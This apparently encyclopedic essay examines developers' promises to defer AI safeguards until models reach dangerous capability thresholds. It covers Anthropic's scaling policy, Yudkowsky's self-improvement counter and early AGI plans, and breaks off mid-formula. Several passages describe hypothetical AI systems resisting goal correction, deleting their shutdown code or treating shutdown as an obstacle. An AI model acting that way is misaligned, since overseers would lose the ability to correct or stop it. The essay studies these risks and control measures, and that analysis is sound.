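# Deferring safety measures until an AI project reaches a dangerous capability stage

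## What does it mean to defer safety measures to a later stage?

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) can put safety measures in place before building a system that might need them, or it can build first and promise to add the measures once the system becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Such a promise is a deferral commitment. It can cover any safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the risk from a system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, monitoring, limits on who may use the system, or protection of a model's weights (the files of numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run). Containment refers only to safeguards that limit what a system can reach or affect. Deferral commitments go back at least to 2001 plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. Since 2023, several leading AI companies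 have published frontier safety policies, which set out thresholds, tests and safeguards for their most capable models.

### The parts of one promise

Version 1.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), published in September 2023, is an unusually complete example of deferring safety measures. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards matched to a level of model capability, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It promised to have stricter ASL-3 security ready before it trained a model that required it, and further ASL-3 measures before anyone used such a model.

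A promise like this needs a capability threshold, a level of ability named in advance at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic set two for ASL-3, and crossing either was enough. A model would cross the misuse threshold if access to the model substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) above what search engines and textbooks already allow. It would cross the autonomy threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive unaided. A model counted even if it needed extra tuning to cross a threshold, provided the tuning cost less than 1% of the original training, because someone who stole the model could do that tuning too.

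Because developers cannot observe a threshold directly, they rely on tests, and the trigger is the test result that is supposed to set the promised measure in motion. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. It also committed to testing every three months, because better tools and tuning can make a model more capable between large training runs. The trigger was meant to come before the dangerous level, with a safety buffer of about sixfold in effective compute between them. On those figures, a model that narrowly misses the trigger at one test can grow fourfold in effective compute before the next, which leaves a buffer of 1.5-fold. The figures were partly an aspiration. A year later, in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic conceded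 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

The promised measures had two deadlines. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would harden its security until it was unlikely that criminals and terrorists could steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense. It called these "containment measures", though they guard more against theft than against the model escaping. Before deploying the model, internally or externally, Anthropic would have world-class experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it, and would go ahead only if they failed. It expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. It would also use automated systems to monitor for attempted misuse.

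Anthropic did not estimate how long all this would take to build. It wrote only that it expected the requirements to be difficult and that they might become relevant within a year or two. This is the weakest part of the promise, which depends on finishing the work within the lead time, the interval between the trigger being reached and the system becoming able to cause the harm. A buffer in compute does not correspond to a fixed number of months, because a sixfold increase might take one developer a year and another, with a new data centre, a few weeks.

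Most of the decisions stay inside Anthropic. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is accountable for carrying out the commitments and reports each quarter to the board and to a second governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. When a test gives a positive result, Anthropic may conclude that the test was too cautious, in which case it must write a new one and amend the policy before training resumes. It also left open the possibility of loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Each provision is defensible alone, but together they leave Anthropic to determine whether a pause is required, even though a pause would hurt its business.

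Anthropic was most explicit about what would happen if safety measures were late. If the trigger fired and the ASL-3 security already existed, staff would make sure it was active and training would continue. If the security did not exist, training would stop, and for a model close to the danger level it would stay stopped until the security was in place. If the model had already overshot that level, the company would lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of information security would convene to consider deleting them. If a model already on the market turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would halt deployment to new customers and check existing uses for an emergency. The company also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause, which matters because nobody can count on a pause that the developer cannot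 afford.

A promise to add safety measures later is an if-then commitment when it specifies both the capability that triggers the measures and the measures themselves. A promise only to "add containment when the system gets smart" names a measure but no specific capability. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a primer on if-then commitments in 2024. In general, they say that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. Companies define X differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two thresholds, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open new ones.

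### Research, building and activation

A developer who defers a safety measure may be putting off researching how it could work, building it, or turning it on. These delays carry different risks.

Two companies are each training a model that may soon be able to help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, and each has promised a filter against such requests. Company A has a finished filter that its engineers can switch on in a day. Company B has only a design, which will take seven months to build. A test now shows that, at the current rate of progress, the models will reach the dangerous level in three months. Company A switches its filter on and keeps working. Company B must either pause for four months or continue without protection for that long. Suppose instead that the test fails to detect the danger. Both companies are then exposed, but once somebody notices the mistake, Company A can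 have its filter running in a day, while Company B needs seven months. Company A's risk is mostly that it will fail to detect the danger, be unwilling to act, or find that its untried filter doesn't work. Company B has all of those risks, and its filter will be late even if the test is accurate.

A delay of seven months is realistic. Anthropic's log described its ASL-3 filters as still under development in October 2024, thirteen months after the promise, and the company activated them in May 2025. For part of that time, the filters existed but most Claude users did not have them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that outside testers attacked the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the launch, while Anthropic was offering that model to the public under the lighter ASL-2 standard. Anthropic then activated the filters with its next top model, Claude Opus 4. It could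 no longer rule out that the model needed them, but it had not established that it did, and it kept open the option of switching them off.

A developer can leave a finished safeguard unused because turning it on has drawbacks. Filters consume computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists. They also have weaknesses that show up only when people attack them. Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective ways around the new filters, which the company then worked to close. A developer that keeps its filter off until a model reaches the dangerous capability stage will find such weaknesses when the model is already dangerous.

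Research is the riskiest thing to defer, because nobody can say when it will finish. Anthropic knowingly deferred it in 2023, when it left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Claude Opus 4 was released under ASL-3 protection, the policy in force contained no public definition of ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* contrasted this with the original promise, and the company replied that the 2023 text was outdated. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that a single company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security able to withstand the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

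Deferred research sometimes finishes early, but a developer cannot plan on that. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method by January 2027 for finding holes in its filters that would match all its outside testers combined. It warned that progress might be hard to predict. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the work was complete on 6 October 2026.

If a safeguard cannot be ready sooner, the remaining option is to delay the dangerous capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing the improvement of AI models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November for much the same reason. The headline *Anthropic CEO reveals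 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) refers to a delay in training. Pausing a release keeps a model from the public, whereas delaying training also postpones the point at which there is a dangerous model to steal or lose control of.

### What the tests measure

Company A's position depends on the quality of its test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For weapons, the Carnegie primer describes an ideal version that nobody could run. Researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give each of them perhaps $50,000 and six months, and ask them to make and release a biological or chemical weapon. One group would have the model, search engines, and textbooks, and a control group would have the same resources except the model. The difference between the groups' success rates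 is the uplift, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 12 in 100 people succeeded with the model and 2 in 100 without it, the uplift would be ten percentage points.

Because the real experiment would produce real weapons, testers use substitutes. They may set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, or ask the model questions about biology, which costs far less. The questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably could not guide a novice through the whole process. A good score is much weaker evidence that it could.

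Even a low score has to be interpreted carefully, because a model can fail a test that it is able to pass. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may decline to answer a question about pathogens even though it could answer correctly, and a tester may mistake the refusal for inability. Others may later get better results from the same model with better prompts, extra tools or further tuning. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated the model's abilities to be low.

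### Safety from the start, and no plan at all

Some safeguards cannot be deferred. One way to keep a model from helping with weapons is to remove the relevant science from its training data. The Carnegie primer notes that a developer must do this fully before the training run, since repeating a run to remove something overlooked would be very costly. This safeguard doesn't depend on a test to detect when the model becomes dangerous. However, the developer bears the expense even if the model would never have been dangerous, and the model may be worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Developers can add other safeguards at various points before they are needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that a non-profit project was free to add safety features two or more stages before they became necessary.

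At the other extreme, a project has no plan. Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own problem-solving rules. Yudkowsky was concerned about a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself and its ability rises very fast, though he thought the chance of one had been tiny. If one had happened, he wrote, nothing in Eurisko's design could have guided what followed, and as far as he knew, nobody had treated the program as a risk.

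Before the trigger is reached, a project with a deferral commitment can look much like Eurisko from the outside, since neither has the safeguard running. But the project with the commitment is preparing in ways that an outsider could in principle check, such as putting a threshold in writing, running tests on schedule and having engineers work on the filter. If a system went from harmless to dangerous within days, as in a hard takeoff, a project that still needed seven months to build its safeguard would be little better off than one that had never made a commitment.

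### Timeline

- 2001: Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*
- 19 September 2023: version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*
- 15 October 2024: version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy
- 15 April 2025: version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025)
- May 2025: Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4
- 24 February 2026: version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy
- 8 July 2026: version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)
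- 7 August 2026: OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on its model Astra
- 30 November 2026: news of Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models

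## What did earlier AI projects plan to do?

In the early 2000s a few small groups were openly trying to build AGI, and they disagreed about when the safety work had to happen. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, intended to build a self-improving AI and design safety into it from the beginning. Ben Goertzel, who led a series of AGI projects, came to favour building simple systems first and learning from them how to make advanced ones safe.

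### The one-step-ahead rule

Yudkowsky used "Friendliness" to mean a lasting disposition in an AI to act for people's benefit. He asked less of companies than of non-profits like his own. If a company seriously believed that its AI might one day surpass human intelligence, it should build each structural feature of Friendliness one step before the AI needed it. For the content of Friendliness, meaning what the AI knows about right and wrong, the company could settle for the 10% of the work that produced 90% of the benefit. He made this allowance because researchers in a company may not control how much time goes into safety, and because no company wants its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs.

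The rule is a deferral commitment with a very short delay, and it works only if the developer can tell which step comes next. Yudkowsky tied each feature to a capability the AI would gain. For example, by the time an AI can resist changes to its goals, or work out that a change would stop it from achieving them, it should treat those goals as a best guess that the programmers may correct. After that point, an AI without this feature would have a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky thought programmers could add the feature early, to any existing system that stored its goals explicitly.

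Other features could not be added much before they were needed. The AI also had to be able to consider that the programmers might have designed its whole goal system badly, a different mistake from giving it a bad goal. Yudkowsky wanted this ability in place before the AI could have a damaging philosophical crisis, but the programmers could not add it until the AI knew that it had source code and where that code had come from. He also wanted the AI to have a tested understanding of what had shaped the programmers' moral views by the time it had any real general intelligence. He admitted that it might not be able to understand this fully any sooner. In that case, even a careful company would have no time to spare.

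Yudkowsky advised companies that put off most of this work to make one decision at the start, which was to derive all of the AI's goals from a single, explicit system. Programmers could later split such a system into independent drives, but combining independent drives into a single system would be much harder. He didn't think any commercial program of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but he wanted companies to choose a design that would let them add the safety features when they were needed.

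Yudkowsky wrote that the only safeguard on Eurisko, Lenat's self-improving program, was that a hard takeoff could not happen. He contrasted the lack of concern about Eurisko with the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the odds at three in a million, and some of them still wrote a paper working through the calculation. The physicists had a theory of nuclear reactions to use, but Lenat had no theory of how capable a program must be for runaway self-improvement to begin, so he could not have done a similar calculation even if he had been worried.

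### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky also proposed an automatic brake and recommended it for every self-improving system, however primitive. He called this "controlled ascent". If an AI begins to improve much faster than usual, it slows down and waits for its programmers. The brake is triggered by a running count of the system's improvements to itself. In his example, a program like Eurisko makes 1,000 improvements on a normal day, such as new rules of thumb, better versions of old ones or successful changes to settings. In the simplest version, the system pages the programmers and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. It checks the count after every improvement because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

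A more flexible version counts only the improvements that no programmer has approved. The programmers press a switch to approve everything up to half an hour earlier, and the response gets stronger as unapproved improvements accumulate.

| Unapproved improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers receive an early alert |
| 50,000 | Self-improvement stops, but the system keeps running and calls the programmers |
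| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts the system down if it is still running |

At the normal pace, programmers who forgot about the switch would get the alert after ten days, and self-improvement would halt after fifty. A two-week holiday would leave 14,000 unapproved improvements, enough to trigger an alert but far too few for a halt. If the pace jumped to 10,000 an hour one night, the alert would go out after an hour and the halt would come after five. Programmers at their desks could keep the system running by pressing the switch, unless the pace rose above 100,000 improvements an hour, because the last half-hour alone would then exceed the limit.

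The margin of 1,000 between the halt and the shutdown allows for automatic learning that continues after the halt. The emergency code at 51,050 is for a moderately mature AI, which can hold goals about its own growth but does not yet know all of its own code. Yudkowsky wanted such an AI's own goals to lead it to halt and shut down. For example, the value it placed on further growth might drop from +1,000 to −100 at the halt and to −10,000 past 51,000. Its earlier improvements would keep their value, so it would have no reason to undo them. The emergency code would be needed only if the AI failed to act on these goals.

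Yudkowsky conceded that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, and would also miss an AI that reached full general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. It would miss both because it records how often the system changes, not how capable it has become. He also expected nearly every alert to be a false alarm, at least as a sign of takeoff, but thought programmers would want to be present for any sudden jump. The limit of fifty days' work was a guess, which he said would "probably" leave enough time.

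The shutdown feature would also become less reliable as the AI grew more capable. An AI that could read its own code might mistake the unexplained feature for a bug and delete it. It might also notice that something had switched it off for eight hours and see this as an obstacle to its goals. Yudkowsky concluded that, beyond a certain level of ability, a safeguard works only if the AI understands and accepts the reason for it. Still, unlike most later promises, the counter runs from the first day and triggers the response directly, so no executive has to decide whether an expensive pause is necessary.

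The counter cannot supply the missing safety work, which was Yudkowsky's deeper worry. The point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own code, not on how much safety work the programmers have done. Slow progress would not help either, because the longer it took to invent AI, the faster the available computers would be, and the less intelligent a system would need to be before it could take off.

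A project could therefore reach the dangerous stage with most of its safety work undone, and would then have to ask the AI to wait while the programmers caught up. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during this wait. He also thought it could not last forever, since the AI might decide that the programmers kept delaying only because they had lost their nerve. A company that had stayed just one step ahead would have a lot of work left, and he warned that it might be unable to catch up quickly. This is a serious problem for his advice that companies stay one step ahead, which helps only if the steps arrive one at a time.

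### What Webmind and Novamente planned

Goertzel's start-up, Webmind Inc., employed 50 scientists and engineers on its AI project at its peak and collapsed in late March 2001. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) estimated that with new funding his team could finish a first version within 18 to 24 months, and that it should be able to rewrite its own code a couple of years later. In the path he described, someone would create a fairly intelligent AI and teach it about programming. The AI would then write and improve simple programs and, with enough experience, begin to improve itself, "at which point the hard takeoff begins".

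The sequence has no step for testing whether the system is safe or for deciding whether to go on. Goertzel described Yudkowsky's work in the same article, but the difference he raised was about timing. He thought Yudkowsky had self-modification starting too early, and his own intuition was that the rise to superhuman intelligence would take a few years, not minutes. That would leave some time to react, although Goertzel did not say how anyone should use it.

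By May 2002, Goertzel was working on a new system, Novamente, and proposed to give it values through a mixture of programming and teaching (Goertzel 2002). He described his ideas as speculative and expected researchers to deal with the subject much more thoroughly once AGI research was further along. This prediction did not include a stage at which work on Novamente would stop until somebody had solved the problem of its values.

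Goertzel doubted that Yudkowsky's approach would do better, because a self-improving AI might delete or reinterpret any moral rules that its programmers had written. He also thought that "be good to humans" was too specific to survive as an AI's highest goal, because minds naturally put their most abstract values at the top and self-improvement would restore that order. He considered the risk of this happening extremely high, believed that Yudkowsky considered it fairly low, and acknowledged that nobody had the science to settle the matter. His objection is also a reason not to wait, because if values tend to change under self-improvement, a developer needs to know how to preserve them before the first system starts to rewrite itself. In Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky did have an early form of containment in mind, since he would have kept a young AI off the internet until it adequately understood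 Friendliness.

A year later, Goertzel said that a gradual approach to true AI would offer many opportunities for safeguards that a hard takeoff would not (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he admitted "doesn't really bring much reassurance".

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, was more confident that there would be time, because he expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and any runaway growth. He wanted to defer government regulation until a project achieved a breakthrough, and thought that regulating earlier, when nothing approached real intelligence, would be counterproductive. He trusted that once machines started to surprise people with their intelligence, the public would become frightened and politicians would respond.

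### Studying "toddlers" first

Goertzel set out a fuller plan in October 2010, in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). By then he was working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Singularity Institute had helped to fund in 2008. He had also held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. Some of the Singularity Institute's sympathisers had told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone. He doubted that such a proof was possible for any system efficient enough to run on real computers.

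His alternative was to build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Scientists would use the results to try to develop a solid theory of how AGI minds and morals work. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing because of the risks, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and keep dangerous technologies under control. He argued that whatever people chose, they would know far more than they did in 2010.

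This plan improved on Webmind's four steps because it included a point at which people could decide to stop. It would be safe only if nothing dangerous happened before that point. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress towards that level. He did not claim to know the odds of a takeoff after that. He was more worried that malicious people would take the early systems and misuse them, or would rush to build something superhuman.

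The decision point was vague. Goertzel did not say what observation would show that the theory was good enough, or what body could choose on humanity's behalf. He also wrote in the same essay that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If so, one of his three options was never really available. An open-source project is also hard to halt, because others can continue with a copy of the code after its developers stop.

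In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be slow, with people closely involved, and proposed giving the AI a strong motivation to consult others before changing itself. They noted that this was almost the opposite of confining an AI in a sealed environment. They also hoped that researchers would revise their designs and ethical theories at each new level of intelligence. The time available for this depended on the speed of progress, and Goertzel and Pitt saw no good way to enforce a slower pace. They argued that governments were unlikely to ban AGI research, partly because nobody could say where ordinary AI ended and the dangerous kind began. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards human-level AGI and reached no definitive conclusions.

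The AGI Nanny was one proposed solution to the problem of enforcement. It would have at least human-level intelligence, wide powers to watch and police the world, and no inclination to modify itself. It would hold back more advanced AI until people understood how to make it safe, and then give up control. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they could not say how such a system would come to power ethically or what would happen if it behaved unpredictably, and that it might be no easier to build than the AI it was supposed to prevent. While one team worked on the Nanny, another might also use a copy of the same code to build a rapidly self-improving AI.

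Goertzel and Pitt also proposed developing AGI sooner. They argued that better computers and programming tools would make the same ideas advance faster ten years later than in 2012, so an early start would give ethical theory more time to keep up. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about computing power in 2001, but concluded that safety work must be well ahead by the time it is needed. Goertzel and Pitt came close to acknowledging a weakness in their plan. They expected exciting results to attract more money to AGI, which would speed up the work they wanted to keep slow, though they hoped some of the money would also go to ethics.

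In 2015, Jordi Bieger, Kristinn Thórisson and Pei Wang made the most direct case for starting with a harmless system. Their paper, *Safe Baby AGI*, argued that any practical AGI would begin like a baby, with no experience and only the resources its makers allowed it. It could not charm its guards or hide its abilities, as critics of containment often warned a very intelligent system could. Its makers should find it easy to notice if it was radically improving itself, acquiring resources or learning harmful skills. Even the most extreme predictions did not have an AI going from harmless to deadly in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene, and they should let the system develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

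The argument gives a good reason to watch and contain a system while it is still weak, which goes further than promising to add containment later. It gives less guidance on when to stop. Bieger and colleagues set the limit at what developers are comfortable with, but a developer under commercial pressure may stay comfortable for too long. They also observed that a system able to read and use the internet might suddenly acquire vast amounts of knowledge, so even in their account some steps could be large. Today's language models also do not begin as babies, because training gives them knowledge from an enormous quantity of text, usually before anyone has tested the finished model.

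### Can a developer add safety at the end?

All of these plans assume that developers can make an AI safe after they have learned how to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, argued about this with Yudkowsky and his supporters in 2008, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In that post, Yudkowsky recalled that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that they would have killed everyone if they had worked. He concluded that only refusing to proceed until he positively knew it was safe could have saved him.

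Legg thought solving safety first was risky. He thought someone who tried to do so without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. He wanted to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that was likely to be the one that mattered, and did not propose to build it first and add safety afterwards. Most of the AI researchers he spoke to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts. Given the choice, he preferred a machine that would only probably kill everyone to one whose makers had not considered the danger at all.

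Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless a developer knows that the plan leads to a good outcome. He said that nobody could make an AGI safe by adding "safety measures" or a "Friendliness module" at the last minute. He compared the problem to finding a 150-bit key, where someone who has the first 100 bits gains nothing by finding ten more at the last minute, because the lock still will not open. Nesov said that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would count as a design for safe AI, and that people should use it if disaster was otherwise almost certain. He objected that Legg's approach gave no grounds for believing it had even that chance. Yudkowsky praised the reply, and had himself told Legg that doing the right thing was not a module of an AI but the AI itself.

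The comparison with a key is persuasive only if partial safety is worth nothing. Another commenter objected that some possible futures are much better than others, so a partly successful effort might still help. The filters that Anthropic activated in 2025 are a module, which the company added to its product long after it had begun to build such models. They limit what people can get out of a model but do not determine what the model itself is trying to do. Nesov was writing about an AI's own aims, and a working filter is no evidence that developers can correct those aims at the end.

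In the same discussion, Goertzel said he was glad that some people were working on theory and others on practical systems. He suggested that if a practical team made a big breakthrough, theorists such as Yudkowsky would be well placed to guide what came next. This would leave much of the safety thinking until after the breakthrough, and it would work only if the team stopped to listen. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, took a middle position in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with staff of the former Singularity Institute. He saw a sliding scale, on which a project that had done more technical safety research could wait longer to build safety into its system, so a project that wanted to wait would have to do the research early.

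### Promises from OpenAI and DeepMind

Larger laboratories later made promises about the final stage of AGI development. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that this stage could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

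This is an odd kind of deferral commitment, because the safety measure OpenAI promised to take at the dangerous stage was to withdraw from the race. Unlike Goertzel's plan, OpenAI's trigger includes a number, but the number is a forecast that no test can measure. OpenAI did not say who would make the forecast or who would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. The clause also does not apply if OpenAI is in front or if the leading project is reckless, although a race would be at least as dangerous in those cases.

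OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the condition. In August 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google, and was writing about the cyber capabilities of its new model, Astra. A rival's researchers could argue that the condition has been met, but the charter gives them no way to make OpenAI comply.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, described a different plan. He said on the company's podcast in 2022 that he had always imagined it might be best to pause the push for better performance as AGI came near. Researchers could then analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove their limits mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists and mathematicians to leave their other work and help. He was expressing a hope, not a company commitment, and he did not say how anyone would recognise that AGI was near or how long the pause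 would last. Researchers would also have to use the pause to do much of the research that Yudkowsky had wanted done before AI reached that stage.

Hassabis returned to the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. Google DeepMind has not announced such a pause. It kept releasing new versions of its Gemini models through 2026, and its competitors also kept releasing new models.

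## When is it reasonable to wait?

There were sound reasons for Goertzel's plan to study simple AI systems before deciding how to make advanced ones safe. Safeguards cost money and can make a product less useful, and they bring no benefit if the model was never dangerous. A safeguard built too early may also be the wrong one, because its designers had to guess what the dangerous system would look like.

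Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined this last problem in a 2014 essay on when to do work that reduces the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the biggest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

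Other kinds of work are less valuable if done later. A change of direction helps more the earlier it comes. Recruiting people to a field keeps producing benefits for years, and Ord thought that an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people in the final year will not make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this point, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He later added an argument from another researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, that each extra hour of early work does more good if the danger comes sooner than expected, because few people will have worked on it by then.

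Ord's advice to leave most direct research until later assumed that the danger was decades away. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A developer that expects its next model to be dangerous has less reason to wait until it knows more about the system, since it can already study a closely related model. The case for waiting is also stronger for some safeguards than for others. Protecting a model's weights from theft requires little knowledge of how the model thinks, whereas a method for correcting an AI's goals may depend heavily on its design.

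### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Waiting therefore gives a developer more knowledge but less control. Companies build factories and train staff around a technology, and people who profit from it resist changes. If an AI company adds a filter late, its customers may already have products that depend on the unfiltered model. Collingridge thought competition made this worse, because rivals racing to improve the same design stop considering alternatives.

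Late regulation has worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before they were required to clean up the exhaust, and that controls then more or less caught up. This worked because regulators understood the pollutants and the damage built up gradually. The article counts such cases as successes only if the environment can take the damage without collapsing suddenly. Control was slower and more contentious when scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred, as with ozone-depleting chemicals. The article also lists AI among the technologies so loosely defined that regulators may aim their rules at the wrong target.

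Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, with low fixed costs and alternatives still available, so that a mistake does less damage. He did not conclude that people should control everything from the start. The same advice is useful for choosing safeguards. A filter that engineers can loosen in a day is easier to justify early than removing biology from a model's training data, which they can reverse only by retraining the model.

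### What should stay reversible?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave the preference for flexibility a mathematical basis by studying decisions to develop land that nobody could later restore. Its central idea is quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn something in the meantime.

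Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a dam. There is a 60% chance that the valley is ordinary and the dam will bring a net gain of $100 million, and a 40% chance that the valley contains something precious and the dam will bring a net loss of $100 million. Building now has an expected value of $20 million. Waiting a year without a survey would gain nothing. But if a year-long survey costing $10 million would show whether the valley is ordinary, the government could build only if it is, and the expected value would rise to $50 million after paying for the survey.

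A developer who wants to put off safeguards can easily misapply this argument. In the valley example, waiting means not building the dam, and the AI equivalent is holding back the model. Once outsiders have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. A developer who releases the model and delays the filter can still decide whether to pay for the filter, but gives up the chance to avoid a much larger potential harm. Money spent on an unsuitable safeguard can't be recovered either, so the argument gives waiting some weight, but only in proportion to the sum at stake.

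Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anybody developed the land. In AI, much of the information comes from building and testing models, so a developer who stopped entirely might learn little. This favours small, reversible steps, such as testing a new model internally with the safeguards already running.

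### The cost of a missed warning

Suppose waiting to build a safeguard saves $20 million, and a missed warning would lead to $10 billion of harm. If *p* is the chance of missing the warning, waiting has an expected cost of *p* × $10 billion. Waiting is worthwhile only if that is less than $20 million, so *p* must be below 0.2%, or one in 500.

Few developers could show that their chance of a miss is so low. A developer relying on experience alone would need about 1,500 dangerous episodes in a row without a missed warning to be 95% confident of a miss rate below 0.2%. No AI company has had nearly that many. The alternative is a theory good enough to predict where the danger begins.

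The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If a safeguard built early has only a one-in-ten chance of suiting the eventual system, it prevents a tenth as much expected harm, and waiting is worthwhile at any chance below 2%. But if the developer will have to build the safeguard eventually, waiting only delays the cost. At 5% interest, a two-year delay saves just under $2 million, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.02%.

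Much also depends on who bears the harm. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer $500 million and the public would bear the other $9.5 billion, waiting is profitable for the developer when its chance of missing the warning is below 4%. That limit is twenty times the one for society as a whole. At a 1% chance, the developer would expect to profit from waiting, even though waiting would save $20 million and create an expected total loss of $100 million.

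### Moving fast and slowing late

Holding back a powerful AI system also has drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tried to weigh them for people alive today. He assumed they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence aligned with human aims could extend this to 1,400 years by stopping ageing. On those figures, launching a superintelligence immediately would raise their average life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

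That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety work steadily reduces the risk, a delay may be better than either. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is:

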